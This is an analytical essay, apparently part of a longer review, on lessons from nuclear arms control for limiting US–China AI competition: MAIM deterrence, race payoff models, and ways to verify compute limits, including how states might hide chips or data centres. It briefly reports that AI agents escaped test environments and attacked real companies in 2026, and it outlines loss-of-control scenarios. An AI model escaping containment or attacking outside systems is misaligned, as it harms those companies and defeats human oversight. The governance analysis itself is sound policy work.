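They disagree mostly about whose weapons a replacement should count. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quotes Thomas DiNanno, the senior American arms control official, calling a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026". Russia answers that Britain and France should also accept limits. China refuses to join because its arsenal is much smaller, although it has grown from about 200 warheads to more than 600 since 2020. The Soviet Union had a similar reason to reject a freeze in 1964, when it was far behind.

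DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* that the Kremlin made this complaint in September 2026. On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. They repeated the Reagan–Gorbachev statement about nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation, but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

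A new ideological conflict may have replaced the old one. Trachtenberg quotes Putin describing an "irreconcilable struggle" over the world order, and by 2019 relations between Russia and the United States were bad. But such a conflict does not explain why the United States left the ABM Treaty, because it did so when relations were better than at almost any time in the Cold War.

### The NPT and nuclear testing in 2026

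The NPT has outlasted the limits on missiles and defences. It has 191 parties, and none of the three leaders in Shenzhen proposed abandoning it. But its members are finding it harder to agree. The conference that reviews the treaty ended in May 2026 without an agreed text, as it had in 2015 and 2022. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that a single regional issue caused the deadlock each time.

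This time the dispute was over Iran. The United States and Israel had begun a war against Iran in February, which Trump said was meant to stop it from getting a nuclear weapon. Iran had not let international inspectors visit the nuclear sites that the United States bombed in June 2025. NDTV's *UN Nuclear Treaty Talks End Without Deal Amid US-Iran Dispute* reports that the final draft included a clause that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, and that the conference chair called it a very important reason for the failure. Iran objected to being singled out and wanted the text to condemn the attacks.

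The negotiators had already weakened the draft to try to save it. According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), they removed a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START and any mention of North Korea's nuclear programme. The draft still covered the risk that Russia, China or the United States might resume nuclear testing.

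The risk of renewed nuclear testing has grown since October 2025, when Trump ordered American testing to restart. Putin said that Russia would test only if the United States did first. Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026) reports that American officials accused China in February 2026 of testing in secret, which China denied. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the comprehensive test ban of 1996, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty still forbids the United States and Russia to test in the atmosphere, but China never joined it.

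## Do the United States and China share a danger from AI?

When the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in 1972, neither could protect itself from being destroyed by the other. The United States and China are not clearly in that position with AI. Both have reason to fear terrorists who use it. But there is little sign that both governments think racing to build the most capable systems is dangerous, and a government that doesn't think so has little reason to hold back.

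### What one country can do alone

Either government could use AI to attack the other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two levels of harm. An AI-enabled cyberweapon might suddenly wreck a country's power and water systems while leaving its nuclear forces intact. A more capable system might find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make a missile defence work, so that its owner no longer had to fear retaliation. A government can do a good deal about the first danger alone by making its networks harder to attack, but it can do less about the second because it may not know what its rival has discovered.

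Nuclear weapons made both Cold War superpowers vulnerable, but the worst fear about AI is that it will free one country from that vulnerability. The United States and China addressed a small part of the danger in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

A country can't protect itself alone from loss of control over AI, because it can't supervise its rival's laboratories and borders would not stop a system that copied itself from one data centre to another. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe three ways this loss of control could happen. People might depend on AI so heavily that switching it off would do too much harm, someone might release a dangerous system on purpose, or automated AI research might advance faster than its safeguards. They think that letting AI systems conduct AI research at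 full speed without human involvement would probably lead to loss of control. Experts disagree about how hard such systems would be to control, though in 2026 AI agents escaped from test environments and attacked real companies.

Both governments have acknowledged the danger of losing control of AI. In November 2023 they signed the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement from a summit in Britain, which warned of "unintended issues of control". China's Global AI Governance Initiative, published that October, said that AI should always remain under human control. But the declaration did not commit its signatories to any particular action, and Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI safety on the day he returned to office in January 2025.

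Terrorists and criminals might also misuse AI. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, with limited expertise, released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that AI could guide a similar group through making a pathogen, which can spread by itself. They reported in 2025 that some models without safeguards already did better than experts on several virology tests.

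Better cybersecurity and faster vaccine development would protect a country whatever others did, and RAND expects the ability to recover from AI-caused disruption to matter more as the dangers become more severe and spread more easily. But one government can't stop a group abroad from using a foreign model. US and Chinese statements on AI dangers are closest on deliberate misuse. The Bletchley Declaration also covered such misuse, especially in biotechnology and cybersecurity, and China's initiative called for countries to work together to keep terrorists from misusing AI.

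### Threatening a rival's data centres

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that supplied training data. The three argue that the United States and China are already vulnerable to each other in a way that could prevent a race to *superintelligence*, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If one government tried to build it first, the other would fear that the builder might lose control of the system, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Either outcome would threaten the other government's survival, so it would try to disable the project before it succeeded. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction.

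A government could escalate through several kinds of attack:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and find out which projects are dangerous.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly spoil a training run or make the chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. The military bombs data centres or power plants.
5. The government threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

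Data centres are hard to defend against attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that one above ground can't survive hypersonic missiles, and that building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as usual. A government that expected its rival to wreck a project would have little reason to start it.

They think this threat already exists without a treaty, but could easily lead to a wider conflict if governments handled it badly. They therefore want each government to state in advance how it would respond to a dangerous project. They also want data centres to be far from cities, and inspections to help governments avoid attacking those that only run consumer services. Citing the ABM Treaty, they suggest formal understandings not to fortify data centres, because a protected project could look like the start of a bid for dominance.

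### A hair-trigger balance

Three RAND analysts responded within days in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Mazarr restates their main objections and adds an alternative in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

One objection is that AI progress is hard to observe. Analysts can count data centres in satellite images, but they can't see what a model has learned or how close researchers are to a breakthrough. Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. There is also no obvious point at which to attack. Testing an atomic bomb is a clear event, but AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that the strategic value of AI increases continuously. A government might therefore attack early and hit a project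 that posed no special danger, or wait for certainty and act too late.

The other main objection is that threats to attack could escalate. Mazarr thinks neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't believable. He also warns that it would make each side watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". These criticisms are hard to reconcile, because a threat that nobody believed would not frighten anyone. But they could both be right if only one government took the threat seriously.

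Hendrycks and his co-authors can reply that bombing would probably be unnecessary, since sabotage could stop a project more quietly. They point out that the results of a training run are hard to predict even without sabotage, which would help to hide an attack. But a hidden attack is a poor deterrent, because the victim may blame its own engineers and try again. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) adds that nobody knows where states would draw their red lines, or whether AI companies and their scientists would be legal targets in a war.

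Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, doesn't let a government wait. Each superpower could wait during a Cold War crisis because it would still be able to retaliate if the other struck first. Under MAIM, a government has to act before its rival finishes building the AI.

He instead proposes that both governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while the United States keeps up in AI, improves its intelligence gathering and prepares its society to withstand attacks and accidents. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the systems AI depends on more resilient.

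Mazarr would hide, disperse and harden data centres, which Hendrycks and his co-authors consider provocative. To them, a fortified data centre resembles a missile defence because it protects a country that is trying to gain the upper hand. Mazarr sees it as more like a missile submarine, whose ability to survive an attack removes the temptation to strike first. Both comparisons could be fair, since a country might use the same data centre to seek dominance and to run its hospitals' software. The United States and the Soviet Union argued for years before agreeing that missile defences were dangerous, and the American debate about data centres has barely begun.

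### Why a race might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, examine the case for racing to superintelligence. It assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument, then try to show that they make the race extremely dangerous:

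- **War.** If the Chinese government understood what an American project would achieve, it would have good reason to attack before the Americans finished. The United States could avoid this danger only if China did not understand, if the project stayed secret, or if China thought it might win the race itself. But if China did not understand, there would be no race. Such a large project would be very hard to hide, and a close race would leave no time to spare for safety.
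- **Loss of control.** A system that could defeat every army would be the worst possible system to lose control of. Its advantage would also be decisive only if it improved too quickly for others to catch up, which would leave its developers little time to learn how to control it.
- **Concentrated power.** The few people in charge of the system would gain the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. An American project might therefore destroy the democracy it was supposed to defend.

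Espionage creates a further problem for a country that wants to win. Its rival keeps pace if spies can copy the project, and has a stronger reason to attack if they can't.

The argument doesn't refute every reason for wanting to be ahead. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that nobody gains absolute dominance at any single moment. Someone who agrees with him can want the United States to lead without believing that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that seeking a general technological advantage need not involve a race to superintelligence. The danger to democracy is also unlikely to worry Chinese leaders, though they might well worry about which of their own officials would control the system.

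Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a rational government builds superintelligence anyway. In it, American officials believe they have a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it. They also believe there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they don't. They regard Chinese dominance as no better than losing control, so they build it. An agreement that lowered their estimate for China from 20 per cent to below 10 would reverse the decision.

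### A worked example

Katzke and Futerman believe that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as the other does too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each is tempted to race even if it is sure the other won't. But they take no position on how likely loss of control is, and that likelihood can determine which dilemma the governments face.

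Let *p* be the chance that racing ends in a catastrophe that leaves both countries with nothing. It is the same whether one country races or both do. With invented values for the other outcomes, the payoffs are:

| Chance of catastrophe | Each country, if both hold back | A country that races alone | A country that holds back while the other races | Each country, if both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
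| *p* | 3 | 5(1−*p*) | 1(1−*p*) | 2(1−*p*) |
| 0.1 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Racing alone beats mutual restraint only if 5(1−*p*) is greater than 3, that is, if *p* is below 0.4. Below that level the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, so both race and each gets less than if both had held back.

Above 0.4, neither country wants to race if it expects the other to hold back, so restraint can last. But a country that expects its rival to race still does twice as well by racing as by being left behind. Two governments that both consider the race a terrible idea could therefore end up racing because neither trusts the other.

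How much the two governments need to trust each other depends on *p*. Suppose that *p* is 0.5 and that a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*. The expected value of holding back is then 3*q* + 0.5(1−*q*), and that of racing is 2.5*q* + 1(1−*q*). These are equal when *q* is 0.5, so the government should hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If *p* is 0.7, a 17 per cent chance is enough. Katzke and Futerman also argue, without these numbers, that the worse a race would be, the less certain each side has to be that the other will hold back.

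The example probably makes racing look too attractive, because two countries racing each other are likely to take more risks than one racing alone. If the chance of catastrophe were 50 per cent with one country racing and 80 per cent with both, each would do better to hold back whatever its rival did. If the rival held back, a country would get 2.5 from racing and 3 from holding back. If the rival raced, it would get 0.4 from racing and 0.5 from holding back.

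### What the two governments believe

Governments can act only on their own estimates of *p*, which may differ, and one government's low estimate is enough to make both race. Suppose that in the original example Washington's estimate is 0.2 and Beijing's is 0.6. Washington will race whatever Beijing does. Beijing would prefer that both held back, but it will race too if it knows Washington's estimate.

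A lead can have a similar effect. If being ahead raised the value of a two-sided race for the United States from 2(1−*p*) to 4(1−*p*), American officials would prefer that race to mutual restraint whenever they thought *p* was below 0.25.

Neither government has published an estimate of *p*, and the indirect evidence is thin. Hendrycks and his co-authors predict that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative was falling behind a rival. They compare this with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. In the worked example, officials who put the risk at 10, 20 or even 39 per cent would still prefer racing alone to mutual restraint.

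The evidence is somewhat better on how each country sees the competition. According to Mazarr, American officials and AI leaders assume they are ahead and can stay ahead. Most accounts of Chinese official thinking, he writes, suggest that experts there see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model, and do not expect to fall suddenly and severely behind. These beliefs make an attack on the other's data centres less likely. They also weaken the case for negotiating, because a government that expects to win, or sees no decisive moment coming, has less to fear from continuing to compete. But they are little evidence of how either government judges the risk of losing control of AI.

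It is also unclear how much the American lead matters in 2026. Anthropic's proposal to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months suggests that the company considers the existing one too small or insecure, though it has a commercial reason to say so. The lead also depends on what is being compared, since the country with the best model may not be the one that uses AI most widely in its factories and armed forces. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* warns that progress could become so fast that a gap of several months would give one side a massive strategic advantage. If Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual, the same gap would matter much less. American officials could therefore consider their lead decisive while Chinese officials consider it unimportant.

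Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the major powers still lack a shared understanding of "AI stability". They argue that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a mutual interest in stopping nuclear weapons from spreading further. They consider a similar agreement on AI unlikely until the major powers agree on what would make their competition stable and why restraint would benefit them all.

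The debate about MAIM supports this view, since even American analysts disagree about whether protecting a data centre would calm a crisis or cause one. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps even argues that developing AI *faster* could make the rivalry more stable.

But the history of the NPT suggests that Boudreaux and colleagues may be asking for too much. The superpowers were already drafting the treaty together when Kosygin objected to McNamara's reasoning at Glassboro. They cooperated to keep the bomb from other countries while disagreeing about what made their own rivalry stable. The United States and China might likewise be able to agree to keep dangerous AI from terrorists before they agree about superintelligence.

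### Keeping dangerous AI from others

Hendrycks and his co-authors see common ground here and cite the NPT as a precedent. They want governments to know where advanced chips are, so that smugglers can't deliver them to terrorists or small hostile states. Companies would have to guard their models' *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Companies would also have to build in safeguards that stop customers from using a model to make weapons.

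The United States may find it difficult to get China to cooperate on the plan for chips. Hendrycks and his co-authors say the plan's purpose is to keep chips from "rogue actors", but their example of smuggling is a company in Singapore that secretly sends chips to China. China has little reason to help enforce a system that the United States also uses against it.

Open-weight models present a different problem because their developers publish the weights. Anyone can download a model, change it and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. AI Frontiers points out that companies often profit by making their models widely available, and that people can copy software indefinitely, whereas a bomb requires scarce materials. A promise to keep dangerous models from terrorists would therefore achieve little if companies in either country could publish them.

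Limiting open models could require China to give up part of its strategy for competing with the United States, whereas the NPT required the superpowers to give up little. In Mazarr's account, Chinese experts accept that open models are less powerful but expect them to bring lasting influence as people around the world build on them. American interests are divided too, since the Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged companies to release open models.

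The two governments could begin with measures that do not restrict open models. Mazarr suggests working together on specific dangers both would fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Companies that manufacture DNA can check orders for sequences from known pathogens, which makes an attack harder whichever AI model the attacker has used. The governments could also warn each other about groups trying to make such weapons. Neither step would require them to agree about chips or who should lead in AI.

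These measures would not be enough if an open model could guide a novice through every stage of making a new pathogen, including how to avoid the checks. China would then be as exposed as any other country to models released by its own companies. That might persuade Beijing to restrict later releases, but people around the world would already have copies of the dangerous model.

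## Could limits on AI be checked?

If Washington and Beijing agreed to limit dangerous AI, each would want to know whether the other was complying. They could start checking very large training runs now by counting chips and visiting data centres. Nobody yet has a reliable way to confirm what the chips computed without exposing a company's secrets, and a determined government could probably hide some chips.

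### A rule about large training runs

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) proposes a useful test case. The United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of compute, and let monitors follow it. Both could keep building more capable systems, but not in secret. Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, calls this a weaker bargain than a ceiling on capability because it gives each government only warning. Even this bargain would appeal to them only if neither expected a small lead to become permanent.

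Compute is easier to check than a model's capabilities because chips, power supplies and cooling equipment are physical objects. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that nuclear inspectors relied on physical measurements that any trained expert could repeat. Nobody has a comparable test to show beforehand whether an AI system will cause harm.

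Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), the level above which Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to report a training run. An H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If a training run achieves 40 per cent of that speed, 10,000 H100s need about nine and a half months to reach the threshold, and 100,000 need 29 days. Either way, the run takes about 69 million *chip-hours* (a chip-hour is one chip working for an hour). Monitors therefore have to check whether the other country has 69 million chip-hours it can't account for.

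### An early comparison with nuclear treaties

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) was an early attempt to judge how hard it would be to check limits on AI. Baker reviewed the verification of non-proliferation treaties, US–Soviet weapons limits and test bans. The strongest system of each type had no known major failures, although it had faced at most a few serious attempts to cheat. Weaker systems did worse. Early IAEA inspections, for example, repeatedly missed undeclared nuclear sites.

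Baker concluded that, if governments prepared, they could reduce the foreseeable problems of checking limits on AI to a level they had managed with nuclear weapons. They would need an affordable way to check chips without exposing the data on them, and a limited verification system that they could expand quickly. All the strongest nuclear verification systems had grown out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union had also told each other where their nuclear weapons were based, which is a precedent for governments that might not want to reveal where their data centres are.

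Baker's optimism depended on chip checks that nobody had yet built. Baker also noted that governments gave AI security a fairly low priority and would probably accept less expense and disruption for it than they had for nuclear weapons.

### Finding the chips

Monitors could search for data centres or track chips from the factories. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking the chips, because the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. Governments would declare how many chips they had and where. Inspectors would visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin this immediately, because it requires access but no new technology.

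Chips might eventually report their own locations. A chip would exchange signals with servers around the world, and the time each reply took would show roughly how far away the chip was. No inspector would have to enter the building. But the chip would need a secret digital key to prove its identity, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. The method also fails if governments can smuggle chips or make them in secret.

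Monitors would therefore still have to look for hidden data centres, using satellite images and signs such as heavy power use. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that monitors could find most sites with computing power equal to at least 10,000 H100s if the owners did nothing to hide them. Smaller sites are much harder to find. If the owners tried to hide their sites, monitors could not rule out ones equivalent to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. On the figures above, a site at the top of that range could complete a forbidden run in a month. Researchers have begun to examine particular hiding places. For example, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines the sea floor.

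A government could also split training among sites small enough to be hard to find, such as twenty with 5,000 chips each instead of one with 100,000. Slow connections between the sites would waste some of their capacity, though Scher and Thiergart expect methods of training across many sites to improve. They warn that monitors might have to watch even fairly small data centres.

The United States and China could make it riskier to hide sites by promising not to interfere with each other's satellites or conceal things from them, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the ABM Treaty. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, studied the verification rules of 33 treaties and found ten promises of non-interference and seven bans on concealment, all in treaties between two parties. Both kinds of rule would therefore fit naturally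 in a US–China agreement.

### Finding out what the chips did

Even when monitors know where the chips are, the operator can use them to train a new model and claim it was answering customers' questions. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six ways to detect this, which they call layers. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 18 experts. They think each layer could work alone if fully developed, so a government that wanted to cheat would have to defeat all six.

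| Layer | How it would work | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps a protected record of what it ran | Common in basic forms, but not yet secure against a hostile government |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs research, and new hardware for the strongest versions |
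| Sensors | Meters record power use to estimate how much the chips computed, and trusted computers repeat part of the declared work | Needs research and trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Spies, hackers and intercepted messages reveal violations | Already in use for other purposes |

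The technical layers would supply evidence for *compute accounting*. Suppose a company declares 100,000 H100s, which can work for 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If monitors confirm that 150 million went on permitted work, 66 million remain. A forbidden run needs 69 million, so the company can't have completed one on those chips in that time, even though monitors haven't accounted for every hour. But the company could continue the run over the next 90 days, or combine its unexplained hours with another company's, so in practice monitors would have to account for a much larger share.

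Confirming the 150 million is the difficult part. Monitors could repeat a sample of the declared work and check that the results match, but they would need a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak the company's models. Power readings reveal less, and Scher and Thiergart think an operator could probably make them misleading to disguise training.

Scher and Thiergart see more promise in a cruder method, which limits the connections between chips. Inspectors might allow groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and only slow ones to the outside. Each group could still run AI models for customers, because sending text takes little data. Several groups could not efficiently train a model together, because they would have to exchange far more data. Inspectors would examine the equipment without reading any code, and the method would need only small changes to existing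 technology.

Whistleblowers could help reveal violations involving both hidden and declared chips. Like the Soviet biological weapons programme, a large secret training run would need staff who knew about it, and some of them might talk. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes are simple enough to introduce soon, but are unsure how well they would work, because a government could choose loyal staff and threaten anyone who talked.

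In late 2026, governments could count chips, inspect declared sites, study satellite images and question staff, but they could not yet rely on technical records of what the chips had done. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of the methods they surveyed needed years of research, and Baker and colleagues expected that people could get around the technical layers until researchers made substantial progress. Chinese and Western researchers are now working on the problem together. In November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argued in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could let the two countries cooperate on a wider range of dangers.

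### Why shared hardware matters

Almost every weapon has some civilian relative, yet states have managed to limit many weapons. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain the difference by two features of a technology. *Distinguishability* is how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones. If they can't, they need closer inspections. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. The wider its use, the more unrelated secrets an inspector might learn, which is the danger that Coe and Vaynman described. The two features produce four combinations:

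| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles in the 1970s, which satellites could monitor | Warships, which states limited without inspectors |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology, which states limited with intrusive inspections | Spacecraft since 1970, on which talks about anti-satellite weapons failed |

An enrichment plant can make fuel for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside. States could accept this because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about their tanks or aircraft. Spacecraft were a harder case. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and by the 1980s armies and businesses used satellites for many purposes. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons and failed each time.

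Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into a "dead zone", their term for technologies that have many uses and whose military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart. Military and civilian AI would look alike from outside, and both would be so widespread that governments would refuse to show inspectors how they worked. Vaynman and Volpe suggest restricting what states do with AI instead of what they possess, but other states could then respond only after the damage was done.

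They reach this conclusion by applying their theory, since AI was not among the 24 technologies they studied. The conclusion also fits a ban on military AI better than it fits Daley's rule, which would require both countries to declare every large training run. Inspectors would not have to decide whether a run was military, which removes much of the problem of telling uses apart. Inspections could still expose secrets because, as Daley notes, the same data centre may serve customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Its records could also show how quickly a country could bring more chips into use in a crisis.

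### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley argues that solving one verification problem can make another worse. A government that fears spying limits what monitors can see, so the other side is less sure that the government is complying. Opponents of the agreement then use this doubt to demand stricter checks, which expose more secrets and increase the fear of spying.

Better software could speed up this cycle. A program that detects a forbidden training run from limited data might also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are. Governments would also have to consider what a rival might learn years later by analysing old records with more capable AI. Each government might therefore offer less data as its rival's software improved.

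The test-ban talks support part of this argument. Opponents of a ban emphasised how well a government could muffle an explosion in an underground cavity under the best conditions, while supporters emphasised how hard that would be. Scientists could estimate the chance of catching a hidden test, but they couldn't decide how much risk a government should accept. Daley expects similar arguments about the size of secret training run that monitors must be able to find.

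The sensor at the Soviet missile factory gate showed that better monitoring does not always reveal more of a country's secrets. Daley wants AI monitoring to work the same way, so that monitors learn little beyond whether a country is complying, and the inspected country can check what they collected. Researchers have reduced leaks of other information in six narrow verification tasks, but in August 2026 Daley still called it conjecture that a whole monitoring system could do the same against a hostile government.

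### Companies, copies and better algorithms

Private companies own most of the data centres and models that monitors would need to examine, so a president who promised to declare all large training runs would have to make those companies report them. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The main federal agency that tests AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. In September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord on controls and audits, but according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, nothing in it legally compels the companies to change their behaviour.

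The Chinese government has more authority over its companies, but its rules leave gaps too. Regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer AI services to the public. The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* explains that the rules don't give an independent evaluator continuing access to a laboratory while it develops a model. The rules might not apply at all to a model never offered to the public.

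Private companies have accepted verification before. The chemical industry agreed to inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 after pressing for limits that protected its trade secrets. But AI companies could easily hire away inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the annual pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000, and that of senior frontier AI engineers at $500,000 to $3 million.

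A government that broke the rule could copy a model's weights to other sites before anyone responded, a problem that nuclear inspectors never had. Monitors would have to catch the violation during training, because afterwards they could only report that the model existed. Scher and Thiergart suggest securing data centres well enough that the weights can't be copied out.

Better algorithms would weaken the threshold. If they halved the compute needed for a given ability each year, after three years a developer could get the same ability with an eighth of the compute. The 10,000 hidden H100s that had needed nine and a half months would need about five weeks, and the run would be far below the threshold. Some models also become more capable when they use more compute to answer a question, which involves no new training run to declare. Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but they would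 then have to look for smaller sites, which are the hardest to find.

### An agreement with a clock

The response window might also shrink while an agreement is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this for a much stricter agreement, in which two countries stop developing more capable AI but continue safety research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, wanted to test Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to pause from 2035 to 2040.

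In the main example, one country is six months ahead. If the follower secretly resumed work while the leader stayed paused, it would need 12 months to catch up, not six, because it learns much of what it knows from the leader and has less to learn from it as the gap closes. The leader's response window is therefore 12 months at the start.

But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and Gan assumes compute doubles every six months. A follower that waits before cheating has more chips and catches up faster. It needs 8.6 months to catch up if it cheats after one year, and 5.7 months if it cheats after two. By then the response window has shrunk by more than half since the pause began, although the leader is as far ahead as before.

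Gan then assigns each country a value for every outcome. Each gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2 and leaves its rival with 0.6. If the rival discovers the cheating in time, it resumes work too, and both get 1.0. With a 32 per cent chance of being caught in time, cheating has an expected value of 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as complying. If the chance is higher, cheating is worth less than complying.

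To keep the chance at 32 per cent as the window shrinks, monitors have to work faster, which costs more:

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Average time in which monitors must find cheating (months) | Cost of monitoring to each country | Value of the agreement after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 27 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
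| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

A country will pay for monitoring only while the agreement is worth more to it than a race, which has a value of 1.0. In this example, the agreement is worth more until month 18.9. After that, monitors could still deter cheating, but neither country would think them worth paying for.

Changes to the agreement or the rivals move the date:

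- **Matched safety research.** If both countries also do the same safety research and let monitors verify it, Gan assumes that the risk of catastrophe under the agreement falls from 10 to 6.8 per cent. The agreement is then worth more, and lasts until month 25.5.
- **Cheaper monitoring.** Halving the cost extends it to month 31.8, where the example ends. The planned pause lasts 36 months, and after that point too little of it remains for a cheat to catch up. If the cost doubles, the countries never agree at all.
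- **A slower response.** If the leader needs two months to resume work, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9.
- **Closer rivals.** A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so at the original monitoring cost no agreement is possible.

These dates depend on assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values for survival and control that determine the payoffs, and the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from another group's judgments. The risks are also assumed, and changing them has a large effect. In the main example, a race carries a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe. With the underlying scenario's figure of 80 per cent, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused than resume work in response to cheating, so its threat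 to resume would not deter anyone.

The model also leaves out false alarms and the danger of exposing secrets to inspectors, both of which would make an agreement harder to reach. With a 32 per cent chance of detection, most cheating would go undetected. That chance is enough for a government that cares only about average results, but a government that feared for its survival would probably insist on a higher one.

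The general mechanism is more convincing than the dates. If chips accumulate during a pause, a country that breaks the agreement later can move faster. In Gan's model, the window shrinks only because compute grows, so a pause that also stopped countries from adding chips would avoid the problem. Countries would have to give up much more, though, because they use the same chips for the rest of their economies.

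### Eighteen years and eighteen months

The Limited Test Ban Treaty was signed in August 1963, eighteen years after the bombing of Hiroshima. In Gan's main example, an agreement stops being worthwhile after less than 19 months. The first period is how long it took to reach an agreement and the second is how long one might last, but together they suggest that the pace of Cold War diplomacy would suit AI badly. The test-ban talks alone took almost five years. If compute doubled every six months, it would grow about a thousandfold in that time.

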